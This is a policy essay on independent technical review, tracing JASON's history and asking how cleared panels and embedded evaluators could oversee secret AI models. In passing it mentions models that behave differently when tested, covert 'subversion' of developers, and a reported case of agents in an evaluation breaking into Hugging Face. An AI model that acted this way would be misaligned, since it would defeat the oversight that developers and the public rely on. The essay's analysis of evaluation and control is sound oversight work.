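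### Oppenheimer's clearance, 1953–54

By 1953 Oppenheimer had left the General Advisory Committee, but he was still a cleared consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. In November William Borden, until recently chief of staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to keep secrets from Oppenheimer during an investigation. In December Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and an early advocate of the hydrogen bomb, told him the commission was suspending his clearance. Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing.

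Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s. The most damaging involved Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had told him during the war about a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part, but he later gave Army security officers a false account of the conversation. The last charge concerned his advice, alleging that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb even after Truman approved it and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

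A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyer, who had no clearance, could not see. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's calls, including those with his lawyers, and sending reports to Strauss. The board considered Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program "disturbing". On June 29 the commissioners upheld the result four to one. Strauss's majority opinion set aside Oppenheimer's advice on the bomb and based the decision on his character and associations.

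The commission had known most of the Chevalier story in 1947, when it reviewed Oppenheimer's file and let him keep his clearance. The main change by 1953 was that he had given advice that Strauss, the Air Force and others strongly disliked. This is good circumstantial evidence that the advice prompted the case. But the advice alone would probably not have been enough. Oppenheimer was vulnerable because he had also lied to security officers. Isidor Rabi had opposed the hydrogen bomb at least as strongly, yet he kept his clearance and followed Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee.

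Rabi told the board that if the commission did not want Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop asking for it. Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire on June 30, the day after the commissioners voted. But if it had lapsed, he could still have advised other parts of the government, some of which wanted to hear from him. By revoking his clearance, the commissioners ended his access everywhere and told the public that he could not be trusted.

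On December 16, 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision against him. Her department had inherited the commission's weapons work. She said that the process had violated the commission's own rules and that evidence of his loyalty had only grown stronger.

### Nixon and the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1973

Nixon could get rid of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) without accusing anyone of disloyalty, because its members served at his pleasure. Its scientists had become a political problem for him on two subjects, one of which was missile defense. In 1969 his administration proposed Safeguard, a system to protect American missile silos. Several former White House science advisers and PSAC members testified against it, and Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote.

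The other subject was the supersonic transport, a government-funded airliner. Richard Garwin, then a PSAC member, led a White House panel that reviewed it in 1969 and recommended ending government support. The administration kept the panel's report secret. Garwin testified against the airliner in Congress in 1970, as a private citizen using public information, and Congress stopped the funding in March 1971. The White House released the report that August, after a federal appeals court ruled in *Soucie v. David* that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the president's science office.

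After winning reelection in 1972, Nixon accepted the resignations of PSAC's members and did not replace them. In January 1973 he announced that he would abolish the White House science office and give its duties to the director of the National Science Foundation. He presented this as part of a plan to shrink the president's staff, but many scientists took it as punishment. The announcement came almost two years after the vote on the airliner, and by then Nixon also resented the universities for their opposition to the Vietnam War, so it is hard to say how much any one dispute mattered.

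Nixon had a legitimate complaint, because a president will not speak freely to advisers who may testify against him the next month. Garwin argued that Congress needed the technical facts to vote on the airliner, and that he had revealed nothing confidential. His argument is persuasive in his case, largely because the administration was withholding a report that contradicted its position.

The scientists lost less than Oppenheimer had. Garwin kept his clearances, continued to work with JASON and joined the White House panel on the Vela flash in 1979. But PSAC lost its access to the president. Although Congress created a new White House science office in 1976, no president established a council of outside scientists comparable to PSAC until 1990.

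### Why one contract carried every agency's studies

JASON's members choose each other, so the Pentagon cannot dismiss them one by one or wait for their terms to end, but it can end the contract that pays them. DARPA tried this in 2002, after JASON refused its three candidates for membership, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office rescued the group. By 2019 that office controlled the contract, and its head was Michael Griffin, a Trump appointee.

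MITRE's umbrella contract set terms, prices and security rules for five years, which spared each agency months of negotiation. A separate order for "program management" paid for the staff, meetings and security that every study needed. Canceling either one would stop new work.

Sharing overhead across many studies made each one affordable. *Trump's war on science*, a Reuters investigation reprinted by Prothom Alo, gives a price of about $500,000 per study, with 12 to 15 studies a year. Congress later authorized $3 million a year for JASON's overhead, which would be $200,000 per study for 15 studies, but about six times the price of the study if there were only one. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* cites a person who knew the program as saying that JASON could not run on a single study.

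### The spring of 2019

The Pentagon began replacing the expiring contract in November 2018. MITRE submitted its proposal in January and expected an answer by March 16, but heard nothing.

On March 28, three days before the contract ran out, a Pentagon contracting officer canceled the competition because Griffin's office now needed only one study, on electronic warfare (Hilton (2019), *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*). She enclosed an extension of the old umbrella contract, but wrote that the Pentagon would not extend the program management order or issue a new one. She did not cancel JASON's spring meeting, but the study would probably take place in the Washington area instead of La Jolla.

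Many accounts describe this letter as an order to close by April 30. *Why did Defense end its contract with the legendary Jason group?* (Mecklin, 2019) repeated a report in *Science* that the Pentagon had told MITRE to "close up shop" by then. Hilton did not mention the date, which was when the management order expired. This made little difference in practice, because MITRE said it was ending its support for JASON "as instructed by the letter".

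On March 29 the Navy announced it was ending the Naval Research Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in 1946, and the decision was not reversed. The committee was the Navy's counterpart to the Army and Air Force science boards, according to Lobner (2019).

JASON's leaders and MITRE tried to meet with Griffin. A secretary told them to use an online form, and his office rejected the request. On April 8 Ellen Williams, a physicist and then JASON's vice chair, emailed to ask that the program continue, arguing that this would cost the Defense Department nothing. Griffin's office turned her down three days later.

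The public learned of the cancellation on April 9, when Representative Jim Cooper of Tennessee asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of NNSA, at a House hearing whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract. She said she knew something was happening and had asked her staff to find out more. She also praised JASON's reports. NNSA wanted three studies from the group that year, including the one on plutonium aging that Congress had requested.

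A Pentagon spokeswoman, Heather Babb, replied that the department had not terminated the contract. This was literally true because the contract had expired, but Babb confirmed that Griffin's office would have no contract with MITRE for JASON after April 30. By then, seven agencies had requested 15 studies for that summer.

Gordon-Hagerty decided that NNSA would take over, but she could not get a new contract ready in time. According to JASON and an NNSA official, she asked Griffin's office to sign a one-month extension. JASON already had enough money for the month, so the office needed only to sign. Griffin refused, Charles Levinson (2019) reported for Reuters in *Inside a Trump-era purge of military scientists at a legendary think tank*. Griffin declined to comment, and Babb said she had nothing to add.

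In late April Williams warned that JASON could effectively disband soon after its spring meeting and would then be unlikely to recover (International Business Times' *Will Jason Group Find New Sponsors After Pentagon Ends Academics Contract*). On April 25 NNSA bypassed Griffin by publishing a formal notice that it intended to give MITRE a contract. The notice persuaded MITRE to pay for JASON from its own funds in the meantime. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reports that the contract would start on June 1 and last eight months.

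On May 3 a bipartisan group of representatives and senators, including Representative Bill Foster (2019), a physicist, wrote to the acting defense secretary. They asked why the Pentagon had canceled the contract, requested evidence that buying studies one at a time would save money, and urged him to help find JASON a permanent home. NNSA signed its contract with MITRE on June 6, in time for the summer's studies.

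### Economy and other explanations

The Pentagon's official reason was that its needs had changed and a new umbrella contract no longer made economic sense. Babb added, in the statement quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019), that the department remained committed to independent technical advice. The official reason is more plausible than JASON's supporters allowed. If Griffin's office needed one study and had to support the whole organization to get it, it was getting poor value for its money. Williams's claim that the program cost the department nothing is hard to reconcile with the overhead money Congress later had to provide.

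How much the Pentagon contributed is unclear. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, Robert Levinson reported that the Pentagon accounted for all of the contract's spending from 2014 to 2018. Defense One and Williams said that other agencies paid for their own studies. Spending records may have credited the Pentagon with money that other agencies sent through it, which would explain the difference.

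The whole JASON program cost only $7 million to $8 million a year, when the Pentagon was requesting $104 billion for research and engineering. It could also save money. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department arms control official, wrote that he had once paid the group $20,000 to examine a proposal for a "hafnium" bomb, a nuclear explosive the size of a hand grenade. The Jasons found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the hafnium program, saving at least tens of millions of dollars by his estimate (POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*). Zimmerman had commissioned the review he was praising, but even a few results like that would pay for many studies.

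A wish to save money also cannot explain why Griffin refused the extension, since NNSA was offering to take over the whole program and a month's delay would have cost his office nothing. The one study that the Pentagon still wanted also looks like weaker evidence of interest in JASON, because Congress had ordered an independent assessment of its subject, electronic warfare. Griffin's office was apparently keeping only the study that the law required.

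The main suspicion was that Griffin wanted to protect space-based missile defense from criticism. He had played a central part in the Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s and still supported weapons in space. On March 12, 2019, two weeks before the cancellation, the Pentagon created the Space Development Agency under his direction. JASON had planned to study space-based defense that summer, according to people who knew its schedule. Laura Grego, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Reuters that Griffin was frustrated by what he considered silly objections.

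That gives Griffin a motive, but the theory has problems. In 1989 JASON had supported further research on Brilliant Pebbles, the orbiting interceptors, so its record on the subject was not simply hostile. Reuters's main example of JASON's harshness was the 2008 study of gravitational waves, which concerned a different technology. And canceling the Pentagon's contract was a crude way to prevent a single study, since Griffin's office could presumably have objected to its topic or withheld information.

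Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists saw the decision as part of a wider campaign against independent advice. The Navy had just closed its own committee, and in June 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate a third of their advisory committees. Officials also had practical complaints about such bodies. Two former members of the Navy committee said they had heard that the Navy secretary was frustrated by the months the committee took to produce recommendations. Robert Gates, defense secretary under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, had closed a few boards, reportedly because senior officers lost time rebutting them.

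Some people doubted that JASON was worth saving. A former intelligence official told Defense News about encountering one JASON study in more than a decade of work, and said its findings "didn't really represent reality". The official thought critics were imagining a plot. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, thought losing access to expert scientists was a problem, but wanted to know who had used JASON's work and whether policymakers could understand it.

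The motive is undocumented. Russell Hemley, JASON's chairman, refused to blame hostility to science, but he was trying to save the group and had good reason not to provoke the administration. Even an official involved with the program told Aftergood that he or she did not know the reason. The evidence does show that Griffin's office stopped buying studies for itself and also refused to take a free step that would have let other agencies keep buying them.

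### What Congress restored

In December 2019 Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON. The House had proposed giving the contract to the Pentagon's acquisition office instead of Griffin's, and the Senate's bill had no such provision. The compromise called for a single agreement that would cover many studies and be open to other agencies, as U.S. Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019) explains. This restored the kind of agreement that the Pentagon had canceled in March. Congress also asked JASON to assess electronic warfare programs and options for replacing the W78 warhead (FAS).

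The directive covered advice on "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security", but the Pentagon requested no money for JASON in its next budget. The House responded by adding $3 million for the group's overhead, and the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 included it, FAS reported.

NNSA funded JASON in the meantime. NNSA's first contract, worth $5 million, was due to end in January 2020, but the agency extended it while the Pentagon worked on a replacement (Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*). NNSA eventually spent $12 million through an arrangement that lasted until March 2021 (Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation*).

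This rescue created a conflict of interest. When JASON urged the country to restart pit production in November 2019, it owed its survival to NNSA, the agency that wanted to build the new pits. In 2026, with the main contract back at the Pentagon, JASON made the same recommendation with much less urgency. It had more data by then, and there were sound reasons for caution in 2019, so the change in wording is weak evidence that NNSA influenced the group. Still, a reader of the 2019 letter would have wanted to know that NNSA was funding JASON.

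In late 2020 the Pentagon opened a competition to manage JASON, limited to nonprofits and federally funded research centers with a top secret facility clearance. MITRE, the only bidder, won a contract worth up to $46,980,753, which the Pentagon announced in March 2021 (Defense Daily). The announcement named the acquisition office as the customer, although HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010* lists the research and engineering office as the awarding office. Griffin and Gordon-Hagerty had both left the government by then.

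JASON is still active, although some reference works describe its survival after 2019 as unclear. It completed the plutonium study in March 2026. That month, the Pentagon gave MITRE a new management order worth up to $7.0 million, which runs until February 28, 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026).

The next umbrella contract is less certain. The Pentagon extended the period for placing orders under the old one from March to August 27, 2026. In May it asked federally funded and university-affiliated research centers whether they wanted to manage JASON next, saying it was limiting the competition because of "the need for unbiased research" (HigherGov). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since awarded a successor. In 2019 the danger was that the management order would end while agencies still wanted studies. If there is no successor, JASON will have money for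 staff and meetings into 2027, but agencies will have no umbrella contract for ordering new studies.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The government can dismiss members of official committees more easily than members of JASON, because it appoints the committee members itself. In February 2021 Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, dismissed several hundred members of Pentagon advisory boards, including people the first Trump administration had appointed in its last weeks. The second Trump administration has gone further, dismissing hundreds of outside research advisers across the government by August 2026, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026).

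In January 2026, the Pentagon merged the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board. The new board reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, and one of its two subcommittees studies how to adopt new technology faster. A merger can remove duplication, but officials who dislike one board's advice can no longer ask the other for a second opinion, and Congress can't either.

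The administration still seeks some outside advice. In July 2026 the Air Force appointed 14 members to its Scientific Advisory Board (Smith, 2026, *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*). In September the Pentagon established a Homeland Defense Board chaired by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Seck, 2026, *Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board*). This board may help Hegseth coordinate policy, but its members are unlikely to tell him he is wrong, since he runs the meetings.

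The deepest cut was to an office inside the government, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 because it did not trust the Pentagon to report honestly on its own weapons, and a weapon cannot enter full production without the office's approval. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its civilian staff from 118 to 30 and allowed it 15 military personnel and a senior executive to lead it. He called much of the work "redundant" and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, about 80 percent of the office's cost, as CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

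The office was overseeing more than 230 weapons systems, so each civilian went from covering about two systems to nearly eight. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support, much of which came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the organizer of the Black Team. The institute's president told the staff that it could not keep all of them without the money.

Robert Behler, who led the testing office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do the work the law required, especially the annual report to Congress, whose 2024 edition was 498 pages long. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to reversing a policy that Congress had set. Only Congress can abolish the office. Hegseth left it in place with about a quarter of its civilian staff, and in August 2026 the Pentagon stopped issuing its public reports.

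## What would and would not carry over to secret AI

The testing office that Hegseth cut exists because Congress created it, whereas the government's review of new AI models rests on an executive order and is voluntary for companies. In June 2026 President Trump told a group led by the National Security Agency to work out how developers could give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House then decided to keep the resulting framework secret. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

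According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the order lets the government judge whether a model is powerful enough to count as "covered", examine it, and help the developer choose which partners get it next. Tech Policy Press objected that this places the most important judgments about powerful AI almost entirely inside an intelligence agency. In 1993 the government let five outsiders check the NSA's SKIPJACK cipher, but outsiders seem to have no comparable role in the new review.

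### Few proposals for a cleared panel

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed a JASON for AI. The closest plan is probably Labrador's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, written for IAPS. *Building AI Surge Capacity* recommends that the government sign agreements with outside experts in advance, including "zero-hour" contracts that it could activate at once. It also recommends speeding up security clearances, since a background investigation can take months. But these experts would help the government respond to a crisis, whereas a standing panel would look for trouble beforehand.

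Other proposals keep independent review without depending on security clearances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for auditors who would see private information from AI companies, verify the companies' safety and security claims, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. De Mooy focuses on procedure and wants written reasons for each government decision, an appeal to a different authority, and yearly public statistics on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided.

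*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single large project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any mental task. The project's board would approve limits on how much authority AI systems could have in its research, and oversight would tighten as AI sped that research up. Such a board could stop something dangerous, which JASON has never had the power to do. But a board usually wants its project to succeed, so it would still need outside critics.

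### JASON's 2017 report on AI

JASON has studied AI for the Pentagon, though not secret AI. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which later tried to drop the group, sponsored its 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. JASON's task was to explain recent advances in AI to technically trained readers, say how those advances might relate to AGI, and suggest what basic research the Pentagon should support. All the briefings it received were unclassified, most came from academics, and none covered the Pentagon's own AI development programs.

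The engineering part of the report still applies. JASON warned that deep learning was weak on what it called the "ilities", such as reliability, verifiability and "attackability". A neural network approximates a mathematical function in a space that may have millions of dimensions, and the function's shape is so intricate that engineers have little intuition about how the network will fail. This is still a large part of why nobody can certify an AI model the way an engineer certifies a bridge.

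The forecast looks poor in hindsight. JASON wrote that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed", and it saw no sign of a revolution in AGI to match the one in deep learning. It quoted another panel's view that machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. JASON was probably right about what most computer scientists thought in 2016. It also noticed an idea that proved important, spending at most two pages on "attention networks" in a part of the report on technological surprise. Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, a design built on attention that underlies today's large language models.

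The Jasons were independent and the Pentagon let them publish, but they still accepted the consensus of the people who briefed them. By 2016 much of the most advanced AI work had moved into companies. A panel on secret AI would need members who know what the leading companies can do, or it might repeat the Jasons' mistake.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A few embedded evaluators, outsiders with staff-like access inside an AI company, now do work that resembles a JASON study. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company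 equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same level of access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

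In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thought OpenAI had fallen short, but welcomed the program because nobody had forced the company to do anything.

All of this concerns company secrets. A company can let an evaluator reveal more, but a cleared adviser's sponsor may not have the authority to waive the rules. An evaluator who reveals too much will usually face a lawsuit, while a cleared adviser who does the same may face prison.

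### Members with shares and friends in the industry

JASON could recruit tenured professors who understood nuclear physics as well as the people who built the weapons. An AI panel would be harder to staff this way. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the expertise needed to test advanced models has increasingly moved into the private sector, where many of the best people own shares in the companies a panel would review.

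Suppose a panelist holds $5 million in shares of the company under review, and a favorable report raises the share price by 1 percent. The panelist gains $50,000, about twice what a Jason could earn in a full summer in 2004. A panelist with shares in a rival company would have the opposite incentive. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, although it used free computing from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either.

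Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is a harder case. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence. But OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

Personal ties are harder to regulate than shareholdings. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. Gyges may be right, but the same rules would have emptied many of the panels that reviewed nuclear weapons. For example, Jack Ruina was a friend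 of the science adviser who appointed him to investigate the Vela flash.

JASON's 1995 study of nuclear testing might be a better model. In that study, weapon designers and supporters of a test ban had to agree on the physics. An AI panel could combine academics, security specialists and former company researchers who have sold their shares, and publish all members' remaining ties. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

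Transluce staff also need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and the company can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The government can similarly deny a clearance to someone JASON wants to admit. It is reasonable for whoever guards the secrets to have this power, but outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has used it to exclude a critic.

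### Reviewers have to run the model

The Jasons could work out at a blackboard how well concrete conducts heat, but reviewers of a large AI model have to run it many times and read what it did. For the reasons JASON gave in 2017, nobody can derive how such a model will behave from a description of it.

AI is easier to review than nuclear weapons in one way, because a reviewer with enough computing power can run a model a thousand times in an afternoon. An AI panel with real access to the model would therefore not have to rely on the sponsor's data as much as the team that checked TRW's missile defense software did.

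Unlike a warhead, an AI model might behave differently because someone is testing it, a problem evaluators call evaluation awareness. To address this, they want to see records of the model's ordinary work as well as its test results, and its raw "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks of losing control may arise then. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Apollo's example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo, tests of the final version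 could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but testing only the finished model clearly can't prevent an accident during development.

The evaluators' actual access varies a good deal:

- METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October, Bot Mutiny reports. They interviewed employees about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI.
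- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports. OpenAI will give them selected models, including versions saved at different points during training.
- Transluce will have six weeks, beginning in early December, with a handful of models. At least one of them is in use only inside OpenAI.

Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. This resembles need-to-know but improves on it, because Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The Vela panel never received the Naval Research Laboratory's report, and nobody could have made a similar public disclosure about it, because even the existence of such a document can be secret.

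### Remits for a moving target

OpenAI has given its assessors fairly specific questions. Apollo will test four claims about "subversion", meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. All four are worded favorably, but each is specific enough that it could be shown to be false. Apollo will also publish a list of questions it could not assess.

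METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the assessment would not cover a problem in a smaller one. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can also run some of its own tests on the models, so it does not have to start from the company's results.

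A remit also needs an expiry date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its more capable Mythos model two months after that, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. An old plutonium pit would hardly change during a JASON study that began in April and reached its sponsor on October 1. At Anthropic's pace, a study of an AI model over the same months would describe one that already had two or three successors.

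Embedded evaluators are quicker than JASON but still slow for this purpose. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on their work at Anthropic, more than twice the 30 days that the government's new review allows, and METR published its assessment a week after they finished. The same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the models the company had on July 15, almost four months earlier.

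Reviewers can also learn from evidence that emerges after a model's release, but less so when the model is secret. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR objected that the company had relied on a survey of too few people and had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It ultimately agreed because of newer evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. By then, thousands of people outside Anthropic had used the model. A classified model would have had no record of public use, so METR would have had to depend much more on evidence it considered inadequate.

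### Judging what a secret model produces

A cleared panel would find it easier to review something a secret model had produced than to review the model itself. Suppose an unreleased model writes a proof that a certain method breaks a widely used cipher. Outside cryptographers could check the proof without knowing how the model was trained or what else it can do, because the proof's correctness doesn't depend on where it came from. If the proof were in a form that a computer can verify, the panel might need only days.

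The cryptographers would still have to judge how widely the result applied. Attacks on codes tend to improve, so a careful panel would name both the codes the method breaks now and those a better version might break later.

Reviewers would need longer to check other output from secret AI, such as a weapon design or an analysis of foreign missiles, because a proof checker could not verify it. Even a flawless proof would give them almost no evidence about whether the model that wrote it was safe to deploy.

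### Publishing a conclusion without its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

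METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than the blacked-out plutonium summary, which hid even the conclusion. But outsiders still can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR, just as readers of JASON's public summary on missile defense had to trust JASON.

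Redactions don't always matter much. In spring 2026 METR reviewed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The pace of AI research is probably more sensitive because competitors want to know it. A military program would have more subjects like this.

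An evaluator who sees both versions of a document can also reveal how they differ. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was not false, but a reader who saw only that would have underestimated how close the company was to a factor of 2.

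The OpenAI agreements have two stricter limits. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that fit the definition of secret AI. Its complete report will still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

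For a classified model, a congressional committee could fill the role of OpenAI's safety committee and receive everything. The public would get less, but could still get some information. Since 1957, reactor advisers have had to publish their reports except where classification prevented it. De Mooy suggests a similar rule for AI, in which secrecy should cover particular technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. There would be exceptions, because even the existence of some programs is secret.

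### Who can end the review

Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. CFR similarly complains that outside testing in general depends on a company's consent, a confidentiality agreement and a new decision for each release. JASON was in much the same position in 2019, when one Pentagon office nearly closed it by letting a contract lapse.

METR is safer than JASON was in one respect, because its work at Anthropic and OpenAI rests on separate agreements and neither company can end METR's reviews of the other. Anthropic also did not pay for the autumn assessment, so it could not threaten METR's income from it. But access matters more here than money. An evaluator that loses access to a company can still publish, though it will have little new to say about that company.

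Publicity gives companies some reason to behave well. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their evaluators, and customers and reporters would notice if one left early. Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee. But if an agency dismissed a cleared panel from a secret program, outsiders might never learn that the panel had existed.

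Congress could reduce the danger by giving reviewers fixed terms, funding them with money that does not pass through the program under review, and requiring agencies to tell the intelligence or armed services committees whenever they remove a reviewer. A determined president could still get rid of critics, but the administration would have to tell committees that could object.

### One classified model and two panels

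An agency might build a classified model to monitor its secret networks and repair security holes without human approval. It might then ask a cleared panel whether the model is safe to deploy.

In the first version, the panel gets a narrow remit, like that of the SKIPJACK review. Five experts have five weeks to determine whether the model obeys its instructions. The developers answer every question, and the panel runs 3,000 test tasks on the agency's computers and sees no violations. By the usual rule of thumb, the experts can be 95 percent confident that the model breaks its instructions in fewer than one task in 1,000. They report that they found no significant risk.

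If the model handles 20,000 tasks a day, that result is compatible with up to 20 violations a day. It also applies only to tasks that resemble the tests, and may not apply at all if the model can tell a test from real work. The panel never examined the model's permissions on the network, the monitoring, or what happens when hundreds of copies work together. An official could still tell Congress, more or less truthfully, that outside experts had found no significant risk.

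An example with invented probabilities shows how little the official has learned. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a serious fault, and that one-third of such faults would be in the model and two-thirds in the system around it. Suppose also that the panel catches 90 percent of faults in the model and none elsewhere, and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a fault exists and the panel misses it is 0.2 × (1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3), or 14 percent. After a clean report, the chance of a serious fault is 0.14/(0.8 + 0.14), or about 15 percent. Even a perfect check of the model would lower it only to about 14 percent.

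In the second version, the agency adopts the arrangement JASON proposed for missile defense in 2010. Outside groups get inside knowledge of the program and money to attack it, but act independently of it. One group writes tests that the developers never see. Another builds a replica of the network and tries to make the whole system fail, first without inside knowledge and then with it. Statisticians decide how many runs the reviewers need and what the results can prove.

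Suppose these groups are slightly worse at examining the model, catching 80 percent of its faults, but also catch 60 percent of the faults elsewhere. The chance of a missed fault is 0.2 × (1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.4), or about 6.7 percent, and a clean report lowers the chance of a serious fault to about 8 percent. Nearly all of the improvement comes from asking about the whole system.

The second review would probably end with a less convenient answer. The groups might conclude, for example, that the model can safely look for security holes but should not repair them without a person's approval. That would match deployment with conditions, one of the possible decisions De Mooy lists. The first such review would also take longer and cost more. But the groups would still be there when the agency updated the model and could rerun many of their tests in days, whereas the five SKIPJACK-style experts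 would have disbanded.

The agency could still cut the groups' budget unless Congress funded them directly, as with JASON's plan for missile defense. It could also delay their access unless a rule barred it from deploying the model until the reviewers had either received what they asked for or reported what they had not received.

### Leaks, delay and false reassurance

Each extra reviewer could reveal a secret. Theft of a model's files could also be worse than theft of a warhead's blueprint, because the thief would already have the finished product. But reviewers don't need to take the files home. Transluce will work on OpenAI's premises with devices OpenAI provides, much as the Jasons worked in one secure building in La Jolla. Six visitors also add little to the number of people at a large company who already have access.

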